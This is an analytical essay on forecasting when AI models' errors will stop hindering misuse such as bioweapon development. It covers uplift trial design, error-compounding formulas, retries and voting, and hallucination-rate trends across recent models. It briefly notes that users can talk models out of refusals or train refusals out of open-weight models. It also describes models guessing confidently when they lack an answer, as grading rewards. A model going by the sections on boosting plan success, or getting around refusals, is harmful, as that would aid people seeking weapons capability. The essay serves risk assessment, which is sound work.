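# Forecasting when AI models will become reliable enough that their errors no longer hinder misuse

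## What protection AI errors give, and what a forecast of its end must state

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain technical subjects, write software and plan tasks with many steps. Their mistakes are usually a nuisance, but when a user wants help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or building a weapon, a mistake can ruin the attempt. The *accidental barrier* is the protection against misuse that comes from models being wrong or failing. Nobody designed or maintains it, and it weakens as developers make their models more reliable. Developers have designated some models as possible biological risks and must decide how much deliberate protection to put in the barrier's place, so it matters to them when the barrier will stop hindering misuse.

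A beginner is trying to fix a washing machine that will not drain. He has a free weekend, sixty pounds and a repair guide with three errors in it. The first error is the wrong year for the machine, which makes no difference. The second is the wrong direction for turning a screw, which he discovers in seconds. The third is the wrong replacement pump. The pump looks right and fits, so he installs it, and it burns out and destroys the control board. A new board costs more than he has, so the machine stays broken. An experienced repairer with the same guide would have read the voltage on the pump's label and ordered a different pump.

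A *designed safeguard* is a protection that AI developers add on purpose, such as trained refusals, filters, account checks or limits on access. Errors can also hinder misuse, but developers don't put them there for that purpose. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous information. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) proposes that providers filter such information by default and lift the filter for researchers they have vetted. Users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal. They can also train the refusals out of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use outside the developer's control. Neither method makes the model give correct answers that it wasn't already capable of giving.

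The beginner also needs money, a shop with the pump in stock, and reasonably steady hands. These obstacles have nothing to do with AI, and in biology they are large. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, discuss two that sceptics stress. One is physical skill that people learn only by doing, which Ho and Berg suspect sceptics overstate. The other is laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Anthropic calls the difficulty of getting materials "passive" biodefence, and argues that cheaper supplies and standard equipment have already reduced it. So the end of the accidental barrier would not by itself make attacks easy. The barrier also never covered everyone. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even non-experts can do biological harm without AI.

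### When an error protects

An error stops a harmful project only when three things are true at once:

1. The error falls on a step the project needs.
2. The user does not notice it.
3. Recovery costs more than the user can afford.

The wrong pump met all three. If any one is missing, the error costs the user some time and the project goes on.

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions) are benign and a few are catastrophic. A raw count of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they give. The protection depends on how many steps can make the whole project fail. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes the weapons-related processes it worries about as "prone to failure", often with one or more bottleneck steps.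 A propagandist has few such bottlenecks and may not mind if the model invents a statistic.

That invented statistic is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are the best-known errors, but misread instructions and wrong conclusions drawn from true premises, which *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also lists, can ruin a plan just as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people trust wrong outputs because they are fluent and confident. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) also counts as hallucinations confident answers where the model lacked the answer and should have said so. Saying so, or simply declining to guess, is an *abstention*. An abstention leaves the user without an answer, but it shows him what is missing, so he can look elsewhere before he has committed any resources. A model that replaces hallucinations with abstentions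 therefore misleads a malicious user less often, even if it answers no more questions correctly.

Someone misusing a model can also notice errors by asking the same question again, since if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. This check fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so it depends on the model's *reliability*, meaning how dependably it performs, as distinct from how well it does on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether stated confidence matches results) and safety, defined as limited damage when something fails. The paper scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails therefore scores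 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Even a user who sees that a model's answers differ may be unable to pick the right one. When Anthropic scored models on a set of hard biology questions, it treated the average score as a more faithful measure than the best of thirty attempts, because a hypothetical adversary "would not be able to verify which answers were correct".

Protection also depends on how hard it is to recover from an error, which varies greatly with the kind of project. Recovery can take money, time and materials, and for someone planning a crime it can also attract attention. Unlike the man with the washing machine, who can ask a neighbour, an attacker cannot ask openly for help, and every repeated purchase is another chance for somebody to wonder what it is for. A faulty program often fails within seconds and can be run again at almost no expense, so errors should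 protect less against misuse of software than against a physical project in which a wrong step shows up weeks later. Small setbacks also add up, so a user who could recover from any one of them may not be able to recover from ten.

AI errors most hinder *novices*, people with little or no training in the field. They depend on the model at nearly every step, so more of its errors affect their work. They lack the background to notice wrong answers, and they probably have no spare materials or second method to fall back on. An expert uses the model to fill a few gaps, checks the answers against what she already knows, and has a laboratory or workshop in which to try again.

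The difference between novices and experts is a matter of degree. An expert outside her speciality is partly a novice, and a novice can check an answer by putting his question to a second model. Agents may narrow the difference further. AI Frontiers notes that future agents could perform steps for a malicious user, whereas today's chatbots mostly give instructions that he has to interpret and carry out. The user's ignorance would then matter less, and protection would depend mainly on whether the model catches its own errors.

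### What the forecaster has to fix

Nobody could score the forecast "AI errors will stop protecting us by 2028" because it doesn't specify the misuse, the user, the model or the event.

CSET advises assessing misuse scenarios and actors individually, since different combinations of user and tool carry different risks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turns this advice into a procedure for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before collecting any data, the evaluator writes down which stages of an attack the plan must cover and how large an attack counts (the paper uses a minimum of 100 casualties). The choice of stages matters for a forecast because each added stage is another place where an error can occur.

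A forecast needs to define "novice" with the same care. In biology, Gupta and colleagues want participants who have taken at least one relevant college course but have not finished a degree in the field. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A recent biology graduate is therefore a novice under Anthropic's threshold but too qualified for the other study. The forecast should also state the user's resources, because they determine which setbacks the user can recover from. Gupta and colleagues gave the imaginary attacker $7,500 in most of their scenarios.

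A forecast should say which model it covers. The main choice is between the best closed model, which people can reach only through its developer's service, and the best open-weight one. The two give different dates, with different consequences. When errors stop hindering users of a closed model, the designed safeguards remain, and the developer can strengthen them or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the only remaining obstacles may be those outside AI. The forecast should also say whether the test uses a version of the model with working refusals. Anthropic gives its trial participants a version without them, which is the right choice for this purpose because a trial of the public version mixes the effect of refusals with the effect of errors. Finally, the forecast should describe the model's set-up. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) list tools,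 extra computing time, specialised training and the user's own practice among the things most likely to raise harmful ability.

### Three events that could count as the end

The obvious candidate for a sign that this protection has ended is a randomised trial that finds significant uplift. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with only the internet or other ordinary resources. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI, when it uses the word, has used it for differences between model versions.) Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. Such trials have already been run with novices.

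Whether a result counts as significant depends on the threshold chosen, though. The *Principles and Guidelines* set it at 0.005 for new causal claims, meaning that if the AI made no difference, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one trial in 200. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a looser threshold of 0.05, in trials large enough to detect a real effect 95% of the time, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. The same trial could therefore mark the end of the barrier under the 0.05 threshold but not under the 0.005 one.

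Statistical significance also doesn't show how large a gain is. A trivial gain can be significant in a huge trial, and a small trial can miss a large gain, so Vaccaro and colleagues reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Gupta and colleagues also require a gain of at least 10% of the scale, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one. Another problem is that the comparison group may also be using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Measured uplift then shrinks even as people's actual ability rises. Anthropic therefore measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Rigorous trials also don't fit release schedules, according to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, so a model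 may already have successors when its results arrive.

The main problem with this event is that uplift is a net figure. If a model helps with nine steps and misleads on the tenth, a trial that gives credit for partial progress will record significant uplift even though errors still stop every participant. A trial can also find no uplift from flawless advice because the participants lack the manual skill to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that future researchers focus more on how uplift comes about than on whether it passes a significance test, and a forecaster of the accidental barrier needs that information.

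A fivefold rise in novice success at least has a size. Vaccaro and colleagues define the uplift ratio as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give five as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. Anthropic's threat analysis used the same number: total uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, and 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. The arithmetic is awkward at both ends. If novices without AI already score above 20%, a fivefold rise cannot happen on a scale that stops at 100%. Ho and Berg raised this against Anthropic's threshold, where a baseline of 25% would imply a score of 125%. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite as soon as one person succeeds with it. (Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and treat it as a flag for a new capability.)

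A ratio also leaves out the number of people involved. Among 100,000 novices, a fivefold rise in the share who are capable, from 0.1% to 0.5%, adds 400 capable people, while a doubling from 20% to 40% adds 20,000. Percentage points therefore seem the better unit for estimating danger. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses them when it examines what would follow if AI raised the share of capable science graduates by ten points.

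The remaining candidate is that expert reviewers find no fatal error in AI-assisted plans. This is the most direct measure, since the reviewers are looking for errors, but it misses whatever happens after the planning. Gupta and colleagues concede that nobody carried out the plans in their study and that their experts' ratings are projections. A plan can be correct on paper and still fail in the lab. A reviewer may also call an error fatal when the user would have spotted it on the first attempt and fixed it the same day, in which case the barrier ended before the reviewers noticed. Reviewers also overlook errors. Finally, the forecast must state how often plans need to be free of fatal errors, because one such plan in a hundred is very different from ninety.

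A scorable forecast might read, with placeholder numbers: by the end of 2028, in a randomised trial on a harmless stand-in task, at least 30 in 100 science graduates untrained in the field will succeed using the best open-weight model, and wrong advice from the model will account for no more than one in ten failures. Existing thresholds lack the last clause. Checking it requires someone to review the failed attempts and record why each one failed.

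## Calculating how errors and error-checking decide whether a long plan succeeds

Researchers can measure how often a model gets a single step wrong, but a forecaster needs the chance that a whole plan works. If a plan has *n* necessary steps, a user following the model's advice gets each one right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different steps are independent, then the plan succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

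A plan with twenty steps and a *p* of 0.9 succeeds about 12% of the time. If *p* rises to 0.99, the same plan succeeds about 82% of the time. Only steps that the project needs count towards *n*, so the wrong year in the repair guide doesn't affect the calculation.

### Adding a check

So far every error is fatal. But the beginner with the washing machine turned a screw the wrong way, noticed, and turned it back. Let *d*, the *detection rate*, be the share of errors that the model or its user notices in time to try again. An attempt at a step can then go three ways:

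- It is right, with probability *p*.
- It is wrong and the user finds out, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. He repeats the step.
- It is wrong and nobody notices, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The plan fails.

A noticed error only postpones the result, so the chance that the step ends up right is the first probability divided by the sum of the first and the last:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

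If *p* is 0.9 and half of all errors are noticed, each step ends up right 94.7% of the time, and the twenty-step plan succeeds about 34% of the time. If nine in ten errors are noticed, these figures rise to 98.9% and 80%.

That 80% is close to the 82% that came from raising *p* to 0.99, so catching nine errors in ten helps about as much as making a tenth as many. Without a check, there is one wrong step for every nine right ones, and a check that catches nine errors in ten reduces this to one for every ninety. A forecaster who tracks how often models err but not how often they catch their errors could predict the end of the accidental barrier years too late. The two improvements also multiply, so a model that gets 99% of steps right and catches nine in ten of its remaining errors would raise the plan's chance of success to 98%.

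### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose the error rate per step keeps halving, and nobody checks anything.

| Steps that go wrong | 20-step plans that succeed | 100-step plans that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 88% | 53% |

Someone who tests only the hundred-step plan sees almost no improvement from the first two halvings of the per-step error rate, then a rise in the success rate from 0.6% to 53% over the next three. Over those same three halvings, single-step accuracy rises only from 95% to 99.4%, so progress appears to be levelling off.

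Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a plan can be before success falls to a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 50% chance of success, that gives about 7 steps at *p* = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. They also tested models on a task that needs neither knowledge nor planning. The model received a list of words with a number attached to each, was told which words to look up, and had to keep a running total. GPT-5, the best model in their 2025 comparison, could handle 2,176 look-ups in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were evenly spread, that is roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. (Adding small numbers is a good deal easier than most things a malicious user would want.)

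A trial in which nobody finishes the plan may therefore come shortly before one in which many do. Forecasters get earlier warning from counting how many steps each participant got right than from counting finished plans.

### Steps that AI cannot help with

Some steps depend on money, manual skill or luck, and a better model may not help with them. If the chance of getting through all of those steps is *c*, the plan succeeds with probability *c* × *pⁿ*, which cannot exceed *c*. If *c* is 25%, raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the twenty-step plan's chance of success from 3% to 20%, and a model that never erred would add less than five percentage points more.

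So success can stay low after the accidental barrier has mostly gone. The sample forecast in the previous section therefore used the share of failures caused by wrong advice, but that share depends on the order of the steps. With *p* still at 0.99 and *c* at 25%, wrong advice causes 23% of failures if the manual step comes last, because it has already ruined many plans before anyone reaches that step. The share falls to 6% if the manual step comes first, since most people fail before the advice matters. A rule that wrong advice may cause at most one failure in ten would therefore give opposite verdicts, even though the model is equally reliable in both cases. Reviewers can avoid this by also checking the advice on steps that participants never reached.

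Biosecurity researchers also use such chains. GovAI estimates the danger from lone attackers by multiplying six factors, including the number of people with the means, their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and the chance that a release starts an epidemic. In its scenario with AI coaching, science graduates' chance of laboratory success rises from about 1% to 11%. The chance that a release starts an epidemic stays at about 20%, so about four in five releases would still fail to start one, however good the coaching. This limit holds only while AI cannot help with that step, and in another GovAI scenario AI raises that chance too.

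The experts GovAI interviewed compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. The chances of passing each obstacle multiply, so an attacker with a 10% chance of passing each of two obstacles has a 1% chance of passing both. Raising one of those chances to 50% increases the combined chance to 5%, and raising both to 50% increases it to 25%.

*Who Should We Fear More* (2020) uses a chain of *N* steps to compare many weak actors with a few powerful ones. It finds that a long chain favours the powerful, even though they are far fewer, but that weaker actors quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls. The simple formula gives the same result. If an expert gets 95% of steps right and a novice 70%, the expert is about 450 times as likely to succeed over twenty steps, but less than five times as likely over five. GovAI estimates that science graduates outnumber biologists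 with laboratory doctorates by about a hundred to one. At that ratio, the most likely culprit would be an expert if the plan had twenty steps and a novice if it had five. If an AI agent reliably performed fifteen of the twenty steps, more people would therefore be capable of carrying out the plan, and the most likely culprit would be a novice instead of an expert.

### The same formula as a case against language models

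The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this arithmetic to argue that today's language models are "doomed". They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. On a seminar slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he defines *e* as the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors".

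Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate per token, *e*, is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that errors are equally likely everywhere, independent of one another and impossible to recover from. He suggests comparing the formula with a model that can go off track and recover, particularly when a program checks its work.

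The main objection in an online debate, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, was that a model can recover from its errors. A model that writes out its reasoning may reach a wrong answer, see the problem and revise it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. One participant defended a weaker version of LeCun's claim, arguing that the longer a model writes, the further it drifts from the human text it learned from, and that it needs examples of how to get back. People correct their grammar and their forum posts in public, but they rarely publish the false starts behind a scientific paper. If he was right, models should correct themselves least well in the kind of technical work that worries biosecurity researchers. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that it is a strong assumption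 that errors are independent.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still uses this argument. It derives a decline in quality by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake, which is equivalent to setting *d* to zero.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens hardly matter. They estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that errors on the rest gradually disappear as context builds up. Concentrating the errors does not help by itself. A hundred tokens with a 1% error rate all come out right 37% of the time. Ten key tokens with a 10% error rate have the same expected number of errors, and all come out right 35% of the time. The improvement depends on a separate assumption that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a text twice as long still has ten key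 tokens, the chance of getting them all right stays at 35%, while LeCun's formula gives 13%. Arbuzov and colleagues present that slow growth as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one test.

The critics are right about tokens, because a model can cross out a wrong sentence without doing any harm. Their case is weaker for plans, where some mistakes, such as burning out a control board, can't be undone.

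### What happens when the assumptions fail

The assumption that errors are independent is the one most likely to be false, and whether it makes success look too rare or too common depends on why errors are correlated. One reason is that users differ in skill. Suppose half of them get 98% of steps right and the other half 82%. The average is still 90%, but 34% of twenty-step plans succeed, nearly all of them in the better half, compared with 12% if every user got 90% of steps right. Using the average therefore makes success look too rare. GovAI warns that its own rough estimates are too low for the same reason. It estimates a 65% chance of completing fourteen laboratory steps, each with the 3% error rate of surgery, and about a 25% chance of completing four operational steps, each with a 30% error rate. But a surgeon who has succeeded ten times is probably a good one, and so is more likely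 than average to succeed at the eleventh operation.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calls the same formula an upper bound because an error makes the next step harder. In a plan without checking, this effect cannot lower the chance of success, since the plan fails at the first error. It matters when users notice errors and carry on. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of a model's earlier answers, and the more they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches the effect as a failure rate that grows by a constant factor at each step. The paper does not fit this rate to data, but a rate that starts at 1% and grows by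 a tenth at each step would pass 6% by the twentieth. For models with this weakness, the formula with checking overestimates the chance of success.

Data on longer tasks suggest that the failure rate falls as work goes on. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) found that a constant failure rate fitted agents' results on software tasks reasonably well, with length measured by the time a person would need. In February 2026, Toby Ord dropped his earlier assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He now favours a curve whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant failure rate and about 0.6 for most agents. On that curve, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% at a constant rate. For a 99% chance of success, however, the task would have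 to be about three seconds long, compared with fifty at a constant rate. Ord considers such high-reliability figures deeply uncertain, because another curve fits the data slightly better and gives very different ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks might also explain the pattern, since agents would fail the hard ones early and the tasks still running would be the easier ones.

The formula assumes unlimited retries, which makes it too optimistic, and for a physical project this may be its largest error. With *p* and *d* both at 0.9, a user who completes all twenty steps has repeated two of them on average. If he cannot repeat any, his chance of success is 12%. Allowing one repeat in the whole plan raises it to 34%, and allowing two raises it to 55%. It reaches 80% only with unlimited repeats, which software comes close to allowing.

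More retries cannot make up for errors that pass the check. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs, kept those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and ran them through much longer hidden tests. Weaker models' programs more often passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with infinite retries. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and wrong answers to harder problems are more likely to pass the check. Using the same value of *d* for every step ignores this and probably overstates the chance of success.

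A user who can't recognise errors may still be able to reduce them by asking a model the same question repeatedly and letting the answers vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with twenty disks and just over a million moves. For each move, they asked until one answer led by three votes, discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted. The system made no mistakes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes makes a step right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). For the twenty-step plan with *p* at 0.9, requiring a three-vote lead raises the chance of success, with nobody checking the answers, from 12% to 97%.

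Voting across repeated attempts removes errors only if the attempts go wrong in different ways. In Meyerson's test, two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves had no errors in common. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that a gap in the model's knowledge produces the same wrong answer every time, and voting only makes the user more confident in it. The size of the step also matters. Meyerson's team voted on every move, whereas Sinha and colleagues voted on the result of many additions at once and got only marginal gains. A novice who asks ten times for a complete plan may get ten different plans and no majority.

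False alarms are a smaller problem when retrying is easy. If the checker also rejects one correct step in ten, the 80% chance of success falls only to 78%, though the average number of repeats more than doubles. Stroebl and colleagues also consider wrongly rejected answers less serious than wrongly accepted ones, because one can generate more. For a user limited to one repeat, the same false alarms cut the chance of success from 34% to 7% if he obeys every one. Ignoring false alarms therefore overstates the success of cautious users who can retry only a few times.

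Assuming that all steps are equally reliable also overstates a plan's chance of success. If nineteen steps each succeed 94% of the time and one succeeds 14% of the time, the average is 90%, but the whole plan succeeds only 4% of the time, compared with 12% if every step succeeded 90% of the time. *Who Should We Fear More* similarly concludes that when steps in biology differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor. An average score over many questions can therefore improve for years while one step still blocks the plan. The average can also barely change in the year when a model masters that step, so a forecaster who tracks it would miss the date.

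Assuming a single route to the goal underestimates the chance of success. Three independent routes, each with a 12% chance, give a 32% chance that at least one works, if the user can tell when a route has failed and can start again. However, Sinha et al. and Meyerson et al. both gave their models the right plan, while a malicious novice will often have to get one from the model. If the model picks a sound plan only half the time and the user has no second chance, even perfect execution succeeds only half the time.

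## Hallucination rates: the rise in some 2025 reasoning models and the trend since

The formulas for long plans require a value for *p*, the chance that the model's advice on one step is right. Tests of factual knowledge seem the obvious way to estimate it, but newer models do not always do better on them. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer (OpenAI, 2025). On PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, both gave wrong answers at least twice as often as o1, an earlier reasoning model. This happened even though such models learn in training to "recognize their mistakes", according to the system card, OpenAI's document on the models' abilities and risks.

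| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

OpenAI published only the first two columns of figures, accuracy and hallucination rate. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that both are shares of all the questions asked. The totals support this assumption, since o1's two figures add up to 63% but would add up to 100% if OpenAI had counted only the questions o1 answered.

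According to OpenAI, o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. The results fit this explanation, as o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions they both answered, about 41% of its extra answers were right. Making more claims cannot explain o4-mini's results, because it answered 21 more questions per hundred than o1 but got 11 fewer right. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because small models know less about the world. It also wrote that more research was needed to find out why o3 answered more questions.

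On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects, o1 and o3 were much closer. o1 was right on 47% and wrong on 44%, and o3 was right on 49% and wrong on 51%. o1 had left only 9% of these questions unanswered, so o3 had little room to make more claims. (o4-mini was right on 20% and wrong on 79%.)

### Two ways of counting

People use "hallucination rate" for two different quantities. The *wrong-answer share* is wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, and OpenAI's figures for PersonQA are of this kind. The *conditional hallucination rate* is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, the rest being partial answers or admissions of not knowing. One converts into the other:

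wrong-answer share = conditional rate × (1 − accuracy)

Out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o1 failed to answer 53 correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 16 of those 53, or 30%. That share was 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini. Across all questions, o4-mini gave wrong answers most often, but o3 was the most likely to give one when it failed to answer correctly.

The wrong-answer share is how often someone who relies on a model gets a wrong answer. The conditional rate is how often the model answers wrongly, rather than declining, when it doesn't give the right answer, and it can rise even as the model improves. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly, answers 22 wrongly and declines 10. Its conditional rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then learns the answers to the 10 questions it declined and nothing else changes, it answers 78 correctly and its conditional rate rises to 100%, because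 it no longer declines any questions. Its wrong-answer share is still 22%, so it is no less reliable for the person using it.

### Why models guess

Five months after the system card, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traced false answers to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Spelling and closing brackets follow regular patterns, so mistakes with them disappear as models grow. Because a pet's birthday follows no pattern, the model can write a sentence of the right form with some date in it, but nothing in its training text labels such sentences as true or false. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. A user can expose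 errors like these by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes.

Later training could teach the model to admit what it does not know, but OpenAI argues that the usual way of grading works against this. Most tests count only right answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has one chance in 365 of scoring a point, and a model that abstains has none, so over thousands of questions the one that guesses comes out ahead. OpenAI's example compares two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA:

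| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. Out of every hundred questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong.

OpenAI proposes penalising wrong answers in the main tests, instead of adding a few specialised hallucination tests. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, when it is more than 75% sure. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has moved in this direction. In its overall ranking, accuracy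 on its factual test counts for 10% of the score and a low conditional rate for another 5%.

The argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why o3 guessed more than o1, since the same kind of test presumably shaped both. Longer training against such tests would explain the difference, but neither the system card nor the later article examines that possibility.

The evidence is against a popular alternative explanation, that reasoning itself makes models hallucinate. o1 was a reasoning model and had the lowest rate of the three on PersonQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model, and it abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less than its predecessors, "especially when reasoning".

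Model size is part of the explanation. In its June test of Claude Fable 5, a large model from Anthropic, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that larger open-weight models generally answer more factual questions correctly. But answering more questions correctly does not make a model better at recognising which ones it can't answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that can't read Māori can simply say so, while a model that can read some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

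The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) goes further and argues that training on large volumes of factual text teaches a model to always have an answer. Its main example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large open-weight model with a conditional rate of 94%, compared with 28% for GLM-5.2, which has about half as many parameters. But the post's own figures undercut this theory, since Fable 5, which it counts among the biggest models in the world, had a rate of 48%.

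Experiments haven't settled whether any of these explanations is right, but hallucination rates can change quickly. Within five months of releasing o4-mini, OpenAI had gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answered about as many questions correctly and gave a third as many wrong answers.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

The best record since then comes from Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A program drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health, software and science, and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model gets no web search or other tools, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

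A second model then sorts the answers into four groups. For a question asking for the heating value of a kind of coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The net score is the accuracy (the percentage of right answers) minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the accuracy minus the net score is the percentage of wrong answers.

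In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of questions and Grok 4 on 39%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, 4.8, because it was right on 36% of questions and wrong on only 31%.

| Model (version 1 of the test) | Results from | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Conditional rate |
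|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | early 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 59% | 38% | 3% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
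| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |

OpenAI's conditional rate rose for most of the year. In the spring, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but arrowtsx.dev quotes its conditional rate as 86%, up from 81% for GPT-5. In July, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but hallucinated more. The wrong-answer share fell from 49% to 38% because the models answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong.

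Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the conditional rate then fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Astra's net score of 44 implies that it was right on about 63% of questions and wrong on about 19%, half the share that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong. A forecaster who had extrapolated the trend in OpenAI's conditional rate in August would have predicted a further rise.

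Google made a similar change earlier in the year. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. The newer model showed no more knowledge on this test than the older one, but it answered 22% of questions incorrectly instead of 40%.

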